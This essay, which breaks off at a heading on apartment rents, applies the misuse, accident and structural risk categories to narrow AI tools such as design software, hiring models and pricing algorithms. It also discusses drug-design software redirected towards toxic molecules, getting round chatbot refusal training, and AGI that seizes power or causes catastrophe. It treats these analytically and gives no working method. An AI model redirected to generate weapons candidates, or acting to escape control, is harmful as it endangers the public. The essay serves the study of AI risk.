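# How accident, misuse and structural risk apply to harms from narrow AI optimizers

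## The three categories and what a narrow optimizer is

Researchers who study AI risk often sort possible harms by how they come about, and the best-known scheme has three categories. Misuse is harm from people who use an AI system unethically, accident is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, and structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and conditions under which people build and use AI systems. The usual examples are, respectively, fabricated videos, self-driving cars and nuclear deterrence. Many AI systems do more modest tasks, such as searching for a molecule that binds to a protein, recommending a rent or predicting what a patient's care will cost. These programs pursue no goals of their own, but their outputs can still harm people, and it is less obvious which category that harm belongs to.

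### Misuse, accident and structure

The three categories go back to *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay on the law and security site Lawfare. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) found that analysts were already dividing AI risks into misuse and accident, and argued that these two categories left something out.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe defined misuse as the possibility that people use AI unethically, "with the clearest cases being those involving malicious motivation". Their examples were fabricated video for political disruption and drones used as flying bombs. The definition is wider than these examples, because a company that uses software carelessly, or profits from it at someone else's expense, may be acting unethically without malice. They did not say where unethical use begins.

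They define accidents as harms that arise when AI systems behave in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. This definition leaves open whose intentions count. That matters little for a car, because its maker, owner and passengers all want it not to crash, but it matters much more when a tool's owner and the people it is used on want different things.

They called the third idea a structural perspective. Technology can create risk by changing the situation people face, even when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed, but any contribution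 they made did not depend on sabotage or faulty equipment.

The three categories differ in what change would have prevented the harm. People who think in terms of misuse look for a malicious person and ask how to alter that person's motives, incentives or access to the technology. Those who think in terms of accidents look for an engineer who could have been more patient, competent or cautious. Both assume that a change in one party's behaviour would have cut the risk substantially. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective assumes instead that in many situations the risk would stay about the same whatever any one party did. They compared it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Restricted access and punishment are remedies for misuse, more interpretable and robust systems are remedies for accidents, and laws, liability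 rules or shared norms are remedies for situations that push everyone towards risk.

They offered structure as a way of looking at any harm, including apparent accidents such as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, structure would have vague boundaries as a separate category. Later schemes have divided the risks differently. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, with Dafoe as a co-author, set out four risk areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

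### Design tools and prediction models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI in its glossary as a system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimizer" only for a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or designs for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The paper's counterexample is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but runs no search. The cap's designer did the optimizing by searching through possible caps.

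The term *narrow optimizer* covers more here than their definition does. It includes systems that search for designs scoring well on a given quantity and systems that a learning algorithm has trained to predict one given quantity, provided they work within a single domain. That quantity is the *target*. The two kinds belong together because in both a person fixes the target and an automated search does the rest, though the search takes place at different times.

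A design tool searches while someone is using it. It scores possible designs with a formula, keeps and varies those that score well, and returns the best one it has found. *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Linden, Hornby and colleagues, 2006) describes how a NASA team used software of this kind to design a satellite antenna. The software tried millions of candidate shapes, far more than an engineer would have.

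A prediction model is closer to the bottle cap. In an example from *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), an employer wants software to pick out good applicants for its sales staff. A computer can't measure "good", so the employer settles for sales figures. In training, a learning algorithm uses records of past employees, each with some features *a* (schooling, experience) and a known sales figure *y*. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, *w*, to make the total error between the model's output *m(a, w)* and the true *y* as small as it can. This is a search, so the learning algorithm is an optimizer in the strict sense. After training, *w* stays fixed. For each new application, the model computes *m(a, w)* once and returns a number, without comparing alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues say much the same of networks that classify images, though they worried mainly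 that training could sometimes produce a network that runs its own search.

The timing matters in practice because the operator of a design tool can change the scoring formula and run the search again, while someone who receives a finished prediction model cannot change the quantity it learned to predict. The outputs also differ. An antenna shape is a particular way of reaching the target, but a predicted sales figure leads to action only when somebody bases a decision on it, for instance by interviewing the twenty applicants with the highest predicted sales. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) count this conversion of predictions into decisions as part of setting up the problem. In their health care example, a team that predicts which patients need extra care must also choose the risk level above which the clinic recommends a patient for the programme.

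### Five roles around one antenna

Five roles are worth distinguishing when a narrow optimizer is built and used: the developer who builds the tool; the target-setter who chooses what it should maximize, minimize or predict; the optimizer itself; the person who acts on its output; and the people affected. The NASA antenna case involved all five, and nothing went wrong.

The mission, Space Technology 5, consisted of three satellites, each weighing about 25 kilograms, that were to measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic surroundings. The developers, researchers from NASA's Ames Research Center, the University of California at Santa Cruz and JEM Engineering, wrote an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies a population of candidate designs and keeps the better ones. They also decided what counted as a candidate, which at first was a wire antenna with four identical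 arms. The program built each arm from instructions such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle".

The mission's managers needed a working radio link. They required enough signal strength (gain) across a certain range of angles, little power reflected back into the transmitter, and a mass under 165 grams. The engineers turned these requirements into a single score, where lower was better, by multiplying three terms, one for reflected power, one for the gap between actual and desired gain, and one for the number of directions in which the gain fell below the minimum. This involved many judgements. For example, they made the score improve a lot as reflected power fell to the required level, a little as it fell slightly further, and not at all beyond that. The score was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the managers cared about, which was hearing from their satellites.

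The mission's move to a much lower orbit showed how much the result depended on that choice. The satellites now also needed some gain at angles nearer the vertical, but the four-armed antenna sent no signal straight up. The engineers restricted the search to a single unbranched arm and rewrote the score. They also replaced its third term with one that favoured an even signal all the way round, because the satellites would spin about forty times a minute. Within a month they had a new design and a prototype. The antenna was a crooked wire of a kind the team thought expert designers would probably not have come up with. The optimizer found that shape using a target and search limits that people had set.

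Engineers picked the best design from many runs and had it built, staff tested it in an echo-free chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and officials, according to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, approved it for the mission. These were the people who acted on the output, and any of them could have rejected it. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93 per cent efficiency, compared with 38 per cent for a pair that a contractor had designed by conventional methods. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006. The people affected were chiefly the scientists who wanted the data, and the outcome was good for them.

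The hiring model has the same five roles, filled by different people. A software firm might develop it, the employer chooses sales figures as the target, a recruiter acts on the scores, and the applicants live with the outcome. Everyone involved with the antenna wanted a good signal, but the people involved in hiring have different interests. An applicant who would have been excellent at the job but slow to bring in sales wants something that the target leaves out, and had no say in choosing it.

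"The target-setter" also sounds more like a single deliberate person than the evidence warrants. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team whose projects included one on car loans. They found that managers, analysts and others negotiated what the model should predict as they went along, and seldom considered ethics explicitly. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who described making do with whatever data they had. If a target proved too hard to predict, they might choose another. Validity, meaning whether the target captures the thing of interest, was one of five criteria, alongside simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. Fifteen interviews and one firm cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that a target may be a compromise between people and the available data rather than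 the product of a single intention.

### Why "misaligned" fits these tools badly

When an AI system does harm, people often say it was misaligned. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) observe in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that alignment is a relation, so the word means little until the speaker says what is supposed to agree with what. The best-known answer comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this as a claim about motives, not knowledge or skill, so an assistant who buys apples because they mistakenly believe you like them is still aligned with you.

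In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano completed his definition by saying that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what we want. The sensible reading is that this applies only to systems that try to do something, so a tool that tries nothing, such as the antenna program, is neither aligned nor misaligned. Taken literally, the definition would make both the antenna program and a pocket calculator misaligned, because neither tries to do anything. Christiano plainly did not mean this. His standard bad case was a system working at cross purposes to humanity, and in the 2018 essay he allowed that the question of alignment may not be meaningful for very limited systems.

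The antenna program searches for designs with a low score, so in the vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues it has a goal, but it is not an agent in the sense that matters for blame. An *agent* in that sense chooses its actions for their effects and would choose differently if the effects were different. If the winning antenna would have jammed a neighbouring instrument, the engineers would have changed course on hearing about it. The program would have returned the same wire, because it could respond only to a simulated score, which did not include interference. The hiring model does not search and is only the product of a search. Christiano's essay warns against inferring what such a product is after from what it was optimized for. Evolution optimized human beings for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that fitness is what a human being is after. There is also no measurement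 that would settle harder cases. According to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), nobody then knew how to express mathematically what it is for an AI agent to be trying to do something.

Other definitions also presuppose an agent, but word it differently. Shah and colleagues define a misaligned system as one that *knowingly* causes harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover biases a model has absorbed in training, but a model that maps application forms to sales figures has no information about what a recruiter will do with the figures.

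Alignment can be defined by behaviour alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes alignment as making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the emphasis currently tends to be on behaviour. Under what Jha and colleagues call Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. A tool can meet this standard, but meeting it establishes little. A hiring model that predicts sales accurately is aligned with the employer, whatever happens to the applicants. The same model might fail under Jha and colleagues' second concept, Social Judiciousness, which counts a system as misaligned if its outputs create or worsen undesirable trends in society. (Their third concept, which concerns systems that optimize for undesirable effects in the real world, belongs to debates about AI takeover.) The two verdicts are compatible because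 they concern different parties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows for both, noting that the intentions an AI is aligned with can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

*Misaligned* means pursuing ends that conflict with those of some party, so a speaker who uses the word has to name the party, and someone or something must be doing the pursuing. A mismatch can exist without a pursuer, as between "good employee" and "high sales". Hubinger and colleagues use "the outer alignment problem" for the task of closing such a gap between the objective that programmers specify and the goal they have in mind. For a narrow tool, it is plainer to say that the target was a bad proxy.

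Harm by itself does not prove misalignment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that unless we fix the relevant intention in advance, we can describe almost any bad outcome afterwards as unintended. He is criticizing the loose use of "misalignment", but the point applies equally to "accident", which Zwetsloot and Dafoe also defined by what people intended. If an employer can say after the fact that it never meant to exclude anyone, every harm from its hiring model counts as an accident.

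Passi and Barocas describe two ways in which such a model can go wrong. An employer might pick a target because it works as a disguised stand-in for race, which anyone would call misuse. Or the employer might pick a target that serves its business but happens to shut out one group, when another target would have served as well and done less damage. The second case is harder to classify, because nobody is malicious, the model predicts what it was trained to predict, and a different choice by this one employer would have prevented the harm. Does every harm of this sort fall under misuse, accident or structure, or do some fall under none of them? And if somebody was pursuing ends that conflict with the applicants' own, was it the employer, the developer, the recruiter who trusted the score, or the employer and the model together, as one agent?

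## The view that every harm from a tool is someone's intent or someone's error

On one view, these harms need neither a new category nor a new kind of agent, because only people can be at fault for them. A hammer has no purposes, so when it injures somebody, either a person intended the injury or nobody did. On this view, the same is true of a hiring model, though it is much more complicated. If the employer chose sales figures in order to keep certain people out, the harm is misuse. Otherwise, it is an accident.

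### One will at most

The argument starts from the fact that people set a narrow optimizer's target and decide what to do with its output. For any resulting harm, either at least one of the people involved (the developer, the person who set the target and the person who acted on the output) wanted it, or none of them did.

If a more capable AI system had goals of its own, it could cause a harm that no human wanted but that was still not an accident, because the system was pursuing it. A tool without goals can't do this, so only a person could be the misaligned agent behind a harm it causes. Sometimes there is no misaligned agent. If an honest engineer mistypes a formula and a design program returns a weak bridge, the engineer has made an error, but nobody was pursuing anything contrary to the interests of the people on the bridge.

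Misuse and accident cover every harm only if misuse is defined narrowly. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which leaves out accidents and incompetent use. They admit that the concept is political, because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wider definition, unethical use, would also include the careless employer, but the line between misuse and accident would then depend on an ethical judgement rather than on what somebody wanted. Under the narrow definition, every other harm is an "accident", a category that covers cases as different as the engineer's typing mistake, a recruiter's inattention and a side effect that an employer knew about and accepted.

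### Drug-design software turned towards toxicity

The view is most convincing in a case from pharmaceutical research. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals is a small company in North Carolina that looks for drugs against rare and communicable diseases. In 2020 the organizers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference on scientific developments that might threaten security, asked the company to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery, as Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the researchers had spent decades using computers to improve human health and had never considered misuse.

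For the talk, Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, directed their own software towards toxicity to see what it would do. The program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them, and it normally steers away from those it predicts to be toxic. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic than VX, a nerve agent that kills in minute amounts. Both men were uncomfortable with the result. They made none of the molecules, did not narrow down the list further, and published a warning with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute.

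How much the exercise proved is disputed. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods from October 2026, points out that the researchers showed how easily such software can be redirected but did not show that the molecules were toxic, since nobody made or tested any. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. She thought that new regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied, in effect, that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons programme. These doubts affect estimates of how likely the harm is but make little difference to its category, because someone who used the software to look for a weapon and then failed in the laboratory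 would still have been trying to misuse it.

The view fits misuse so well because anything that meets the user's target is harmful. If a person wants a poison and sets toxicity as the target, every molecule that meets it is toxic. They may not expect the structure the software returns or understand how it works, but it is the kind of thing they asked for. Any of the 40,000 molecules would have served their purpose, so it doesn't matter who or what picked the particular one. The hiring model is different because many ways of selecting good sales staff harm nobody.

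The exercise was not misuse, because Ekins and Urbina wanted to give a warning. The software still ran just as it would have for a poisoner. Anderljung and Hazell mention another innocent reason for generating such a list, which is research into countermeasures. So even when the target is toxicity, it doesn't establish the intent of the person who set it. If someone had stolen the company's list and used it, the thief would have misused it, not the people who set the target. The molecules, score and program would be the same in each case, and only the person's purpose would differ, which is good evidence that we are classifying the purpose.

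The researchers' own proposals treated the problem as one of misuse. They proposed access to sensitive models through a developer-controlled interface, a hotline for reporting people who work on toxic molecules for non-medical ends, and better ethical training for science students. They also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two more papers followed, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (2022) and *AI in drug discovery* (2023). "Dual-use" means useful for both beneficial and harmful purposes.

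The discussion has since turned to models trained on biological data. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) want developers to evaluate the most dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, from June 2026, proposes that reviewers weigh risks and benefits at an earlier stage. Both proposals are meant to give someone a chance to stop a person with bad intentions, which makes sense if bad intentions are the problem.

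### Bensinger's rule for plans that go wrong

People have defended the split between intended and unintended harm most explicitly when arguing about systems much more powerful than narrow optimizers. In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the split in a short post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, and several other researchers answered him in the comments. The post is about "x-risk", meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, and most of its examples involve AGI, a hypothetical AI at least as capable as people in every area.

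Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, asked what words Krueger would use for the obvious difference between a story in which an AGI kills everybody and the people who switched it on wanted that, and one in which they did not. Byrnes said he needs some way to mark the distinction because newcomers tend to assume he means that people wanted the outcome, even after he has told them many times that he means the opposite. Rob Bensinger agreed, writing that the terminology might not be ideal but that it is natural to distinguish cases where an AGI's developers intended the very bad thing it did from cases where they did not.

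Bensinger added a rule for cases where the intent was malicious but the disaster was unintended. If someone builds an AGI to become dictator but fails to align it and loses control, Bensinger classifies the disaster as an accident, because what the builder wanted to do with the AI makes no difference if they are completely unable to achieve it. The disaster would unfold much as it would for any other developer who lost control.

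This rule makes sense for AGI. A would-be dictator and a philanthropist who made the same technical mistake would face much the same catastrophe, so their motives explain very little of the outcome. Better technical work might have prevented it in both cases. This leaves open whether the rule also works for a tool.

A poisoner might use design software to find a toxin, have it made, and kill a neighbour instead of the intended victim. This death belongs with misuse, although on a literal reading of the rule it is an accident because the plan failed. Bensinger's reason for the rule does not apply here, since nothing ran out of control in the way an AGI might. The software kept to the target it was given, and that target was toxicity because of the poisoner's motive. A chemist who used the same software to look for a medicine, and was equally careless with parcels, would not have killed the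 neighbour, because there would have been no poison. Changing the poisoner's motive, or denying this person access to the software, would have prevented the death.

The rule does carry over in some cases. Suppose an employer sets out to exclude older applicants, but the staff records are so badly scrambled that the model rejects people more or less at random. An honest employer with the same records would have rejected the same applicants, so the malice had no effect on who was harmed, and the remedy is cleaner data.

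For tools, the useful question is whether the harm would have been much the same if the user's purpose had been innocent. With an out-of-control AGI, the answer is usually yes, which is why Bensinger could state his rule so simply. With a tool, the answer is yes only if the failure shapes the harm far more than the user's purpose does. That will be less common, because a tool has no goals of its own to replace the user's.

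Even when a harm counts as an accident, someone may still need to be stopped. Anderljung and Hazell note that an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder, since sanctions often apply to an attempt whether or not it succeeds. Similarly, the outcome for the employer with the scrambled records was an accident, but the employer will get the model they originally wanted once somebody repairs the data.

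### What "accident" excuses

Krueger was concerned about negligence. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without accounting for harm to other people, as he thinks they do with any such technology unless regulation stops them. He argued that calling the resulting harm an accident absolves the people responsible, who should have known better and in some cases did. He thought calling it misuse was also wrong, because the word suggests malicious intent. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. He later clarified that he mainly objected to using the two words as a dichotomy.

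Several replies discussed what "accident" means. John Wentworth said he associates the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, later first author on Google DeepMind's scheme of four risk areas, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the term that excused everyone, because it suggests that no person or organization was in the wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but he worried that blaming developers would lead people to think the solution was simply to be more careful, when incentives push developers to be less careful.

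Byrnes was baffled by the idea that accidents are blameless. If your friends dare you to drive with your eyes closed and you crash into a shop, the crash is an accident and it is your fault. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partially melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu reported that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it implies that nobody was at fault. A child who has broken a vase says "it was an accident", hoping to avoid blame. Byrnes answered that the child is asking to be blamed less than for breaking it deliberately, and that a parent who says "you should have been more careful" has accepted that it was an accident.

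Byrnes and his allies have the stronger argument. "Accident" can mean that somebody did not intend the harm, whether or not they took enough care, and engineers have long used it that way. Bensinger also had a practical objection to replacing it with a word like "recklessness", because developers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was for other people. But the word does have the connotation Krueger dislikes, as the road-safety example shows, and company press offices will exploit it.

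Krueger had a better argument than the one about connotations. He replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and he asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or merely that it was a known or predictable result of their actions. Many harms from tools would be classified differently depending on the answer.

Take the hiring model again. An analyst warns the employer that a model trained on sales figures will turn away most applicants who took years off to raise children. The employer uses it anyway, because it predicts sales well. The employer did not seek the exclusion and would be just as happy if those applicants scored highly. If intending means seeking, this is an accident, though it is odd to call something an accident when there is a memo predicting it. It isn't misuse in Anderljung and Hazell's sense either, since the employer is using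 the model to achieve sales. Seb Farquhar, another participant, read Krueger as saying that negligent but unintended events sit between accident and misuse. The employer's choice sits there too, although it is worse than negligence, because the employer knew. (The law has several names for this middle ground.)

A defender of the two categories can broaden either one. Misuse could include knowingly going ahead with a harm without good reason. That is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by unethical use, but misuse would then no longer depend only on what somebody wanted. Alternatively, accident could include every unsought harm, however well known, without implying anything about blame. This keeps the categories exhaustive, but calling a harm an accident would no longer help identify a remedy. A more patient or competent engineer would not have helped the applicants, because the model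 predicted sales as it was meant to and the employer had already heard the warning.

The employer in the example knows that it is misaligned with the excluded applicants, but the harm to them is still an accident under the narrow definition of misuse. So identifying a misaligned person behind a harm does not settle whether the harm is misuse or an accident.

Tools make this middle ground bigger because they repeat the same behavior. Dagon, a commenter on Krueger's post, observed that "accident" usually suggests a single unexpected outcome, not a repeated pattern of risk. If a hiring model wrongly rejects a hundred applicants, the cause may be an honest oversight. But once they have complained and someone has checked, the next hundred wrongful rejections are a known side effect, even though the software hasn't changed. How the harm is classified therefore depends on when it happened and what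 the employer knew by then.

### Tools that obey anyone

Even if people supply all the bad intentions, an obedient tool may not be the safest kind of AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that a misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, but that a person who wants to seize power with an AGI needs it to carry out a long plan reliably, and so needs it to be at least partly aligned with them. Progress on alignment could therefore reduce the risk from misaligned AGI and increase the risk of this kind of misuse. The paper is about AGI that pursues goals, so applying its argument to narrow optimizers requires some care.

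Their claim is about practice, and they do not think it follows from the meaning of "aligned". An AGI aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would leave out no potential victims. But training on human feedback, for example, makes a system more helpful and easier to steer, and people with enough access can use similar training to remove someone else's safeguards. They call the matter "necessarily speculative", and they expect that measures such as slowing a race between companies could reduce both dangers.

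Their discussion of agency is more useful for narrow tools. An AGI that was firmly committed to resisting misuse would probably succeed most of the time, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. A system that is not an agent can't resist on purpose. They suggest in a footnote that less agency means less risk from misalignment and more from misuse. They also allow that the trade-off between alignment and misuse might exist for present-day AI, with less at stake.

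A narrow optimizer is at the far end of that scale, because it can't plot against anyone or refuse a request. When companies train a chatbot to turn down dangerous requests, users who want dangerous answers have to find a way round the training. Ekins and Urbina had no such training to get round. Urbina told Scientific American that the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". If better alignment means making a tool like this follow its target more faithfully, it doesn't help. A program that predicts toxicity more accurately is more useful both to people who want to avoid poisons and to people who want to make them.

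Any refusal has to come from people around the tool. Ekins suggested an interface that would let users generate only molecules with low predicted toxicity. Anderljung and Hazell add an approval process for researchers with a legitimate need and a log of who generated what. They think it is probably more important that companies that synthesize chemicals to order screen those orders. They warn that nearly every such restriction also hinders good uses. The case for restrictions is stronger when the possible harm is very large, when the restrictions interfere little with ordinary work, and when the damage is hard to limit afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell believe chemical weapons meet these conditions.

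Even if people are the only agents, several of them can contribute to one harm. Suppose a company publishes a powerful design tool with no checks on its use, and a stranger uses it to make a poison that kills people. The stranger intended the deaths, while the company did not but may have been careless. The same deaths are then misuse by the stranger and an accident on the company's part, so the view covers this case only if a harm can come from both intent and error. A defender of the view can say that one person's intent is enough to make the whole case misuse, which is reasonable for most purposes. But that label hides the company's part in the deaths, and Krueger objected to the word "accident" for a similar reason.

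In some cases it is hard to find either intent or error. During the argument, Byrnes came to agree that the risks from AGI can't be divided into accident and misuse. He imagined two countries at war, each with an AGI that its generals have told to win even at the cost of bystanders. Together the AGIs kill everybody. Both did what their generals wanted, so by Byrnes's definition there was no accident, and he didn't think either side had to be a bad actor. Krueger objected that it would be odd to say anyone had intended that outcome. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a less extreme example, in which armies move towards autonomous weapons because each fears that the other will get them first.

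Neither example depends on the AI having goals. If the generals had obedient targeting software instead of AGIs, they could still fight until nobody was left. Strictly speaking, this would be an accident, because no one wanted it. But no software would have failed, and if only one general had been more careful, that general might simply have lost the war.

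## The view that some harms belong to the situation and to no single actor

On the structural view, much of the harm from AI resembles the case of the two warring generals. People with ordinary motives use tools that work, and the harm comes from the incentives their situation gives each of them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe took their main example from nuclear deterrence. A country whose missiles and submarines would survive a surprise attack can wait in a crisis, because it could still strike back. Software that became very good at finding submarines in sensor data would take away that security, and even a government that only wanted to defend itself would then have a reason to fire first. Such software is a narrow predictive optimizer, and in this scenario its predictions are correct. The war itself might not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought it remained to be seen how plausible the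 scenario is.

A government that merely fears its rival's software already has a reason to fire first, so, unlike in the case of the toxic molecules, there may be no output that did the damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's more everyday examples are similar. If AI makes it cheaper to collect personal data and easier to profit from it, more companies will collect it, and people will lose privacy even if no single company does anything unusual.

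### The brake on the Uber car

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also asked how people's surroundings affect the AI they build. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that a car that braked too readily would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

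Pressures on people at Uber changed the software, so more cautious engineering would have helped, as would rules that made it easier for the engineers to be cautious. In the nuclear example, the software changes the pressures on people, and the danger comes from how well it finds submarines. More careful work on it would only make the problem worse.

The Uber crash is also a weaker example of a harm that belongs to no single actor, because the victim would probably have lived if the engineers had left the brake enabled. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* objected to its description of the crash as an accident. The commenter argued that the engineers had chosen to put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves they had no choice because their livelihoods were at risk.

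Testing the structural reading means imagining other engineers in the same jobs, with the same chief executive and competitors, rather than the same engineers behaving better. If most of them would also have switched the brake off, the pressure explains the decision better than the individuals do. That is plausible, but the investigations of one crash cannot establish it.

### Pricing programs that learn to charge more

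The evidence from pricing is better, because researchers can run the same simulated market thousands of times. Economists have long worried about collusion, in which sellers keep prices high together instead of competing. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements and applies much less to tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without communicating.

The best-known simulations are in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which put two pricing programs in a simulated market. Each program sold one product and aimed to maximize its own firm's long-run profit. In every period, each program picked one of 15 prices, ranging from a little below the competitive price to a little above the price that would maximize the two firms' joint profit. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

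The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with an entry *Q(s, a)* for every situation *s* and price *a*. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging price *a* and earning a profit *π*, the program updates that one entry:

new *Q(s, a)* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q(s, a)* + *α* × (*π* + *δ* × the highest *Q* in the next situation)

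*α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and *δ* sets how much future profits count. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly often picks the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and treated a session as finished once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. Reaching that point typically took several hundred thousand periods or more.

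They measured the outcome as

*Δ* = (*π̄* − *πN*) / (*πM* − *πN*)

where *π̄* is the average profit per firm at the end, *πN* is the profit under competition and *πM* is the profit under perfect collusion. A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Across all the learning settings they tried, *Δ* was between 0.7 and 0.9. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

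High prices alone don't prove collusion, since a program may not have learned that a lower price would earn more. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, and then both gradually returned to the old prices. In more than 95 per cent of cases, this response made the original cut unprofitable. When the programs had no memory, and so could not respond to a cut, they priced almost competitively.

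If this is how it works, the simulation is close to a pure case of structural harm. Each program serves its owner faithfully, the owners want nothing worse than to make money, and an owner who cut prices alone would lose by it. (A program that learns from the effects of its own prices is less obviously a mere tool than the antenna software was, but it pursues nothing beyond the profit its owner asked for.)

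Recent work has cast doubt on the explanation, though not on the high prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, recreated the same market and saw the same pattern after a forced price cut. After testing the finished strategies with learning switched off, they concluded that the programs keep prices high because they never try the price cuts that would be profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) obtains high prices from much simpler software that has no way of punishing a competitor. The software estimates demand with a flawed model and then picks the best price for that estimate.

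Whether the harm is structural depends on which explanation is right. If cutting prices wouldn't raise a seller's profit, no seller has a reason to do it alone, and the harm is structural. But if a price cut would raise profit and the program has failed to find it, the high prices look more like an accident, because the program is falling short of its target. A better engineer could then increase one firm's profit and lower prices for customers. This accident is unusual in that it benefits the firms, so they have little reason to look for it.

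The developer's choices matter too. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which programs that learned what every possible price would have earned ended up with competitive prices, while programs that learned only from the prices they had charged ended up with higher ones. The structural explanation could still hold for other software. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced programs sometimes learn collusive strategies that are best responses to each other, and learn them much faster than Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

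### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely disclose what software they use. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt pricing changes that suggest a station had started using software. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread. Because stations that choose to adopt may differ from those that don't, they also used adoption by a station's headquarters, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

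Profit margins rose only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. The increase in those fully adopting markets was 30 per cent, according to MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by one of the economists. If the software had only helped each station price more efficiently, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

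If margins rise only when all three stations adopt the software, any one of them could have kept margins down by not adopting it. This counts against the view that no single actor matters. It does not follow that margins would fall again if one station later dropped the software.

The German result and most of the simulations concern very few sellers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that, in both theory and laboratory experiments, collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows. A shared software supplier is one way around that difficulty. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss the possibility that a software provider acts as a hub, with the firms that adopt its product as the spokes.

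### RealPage and apartment rents

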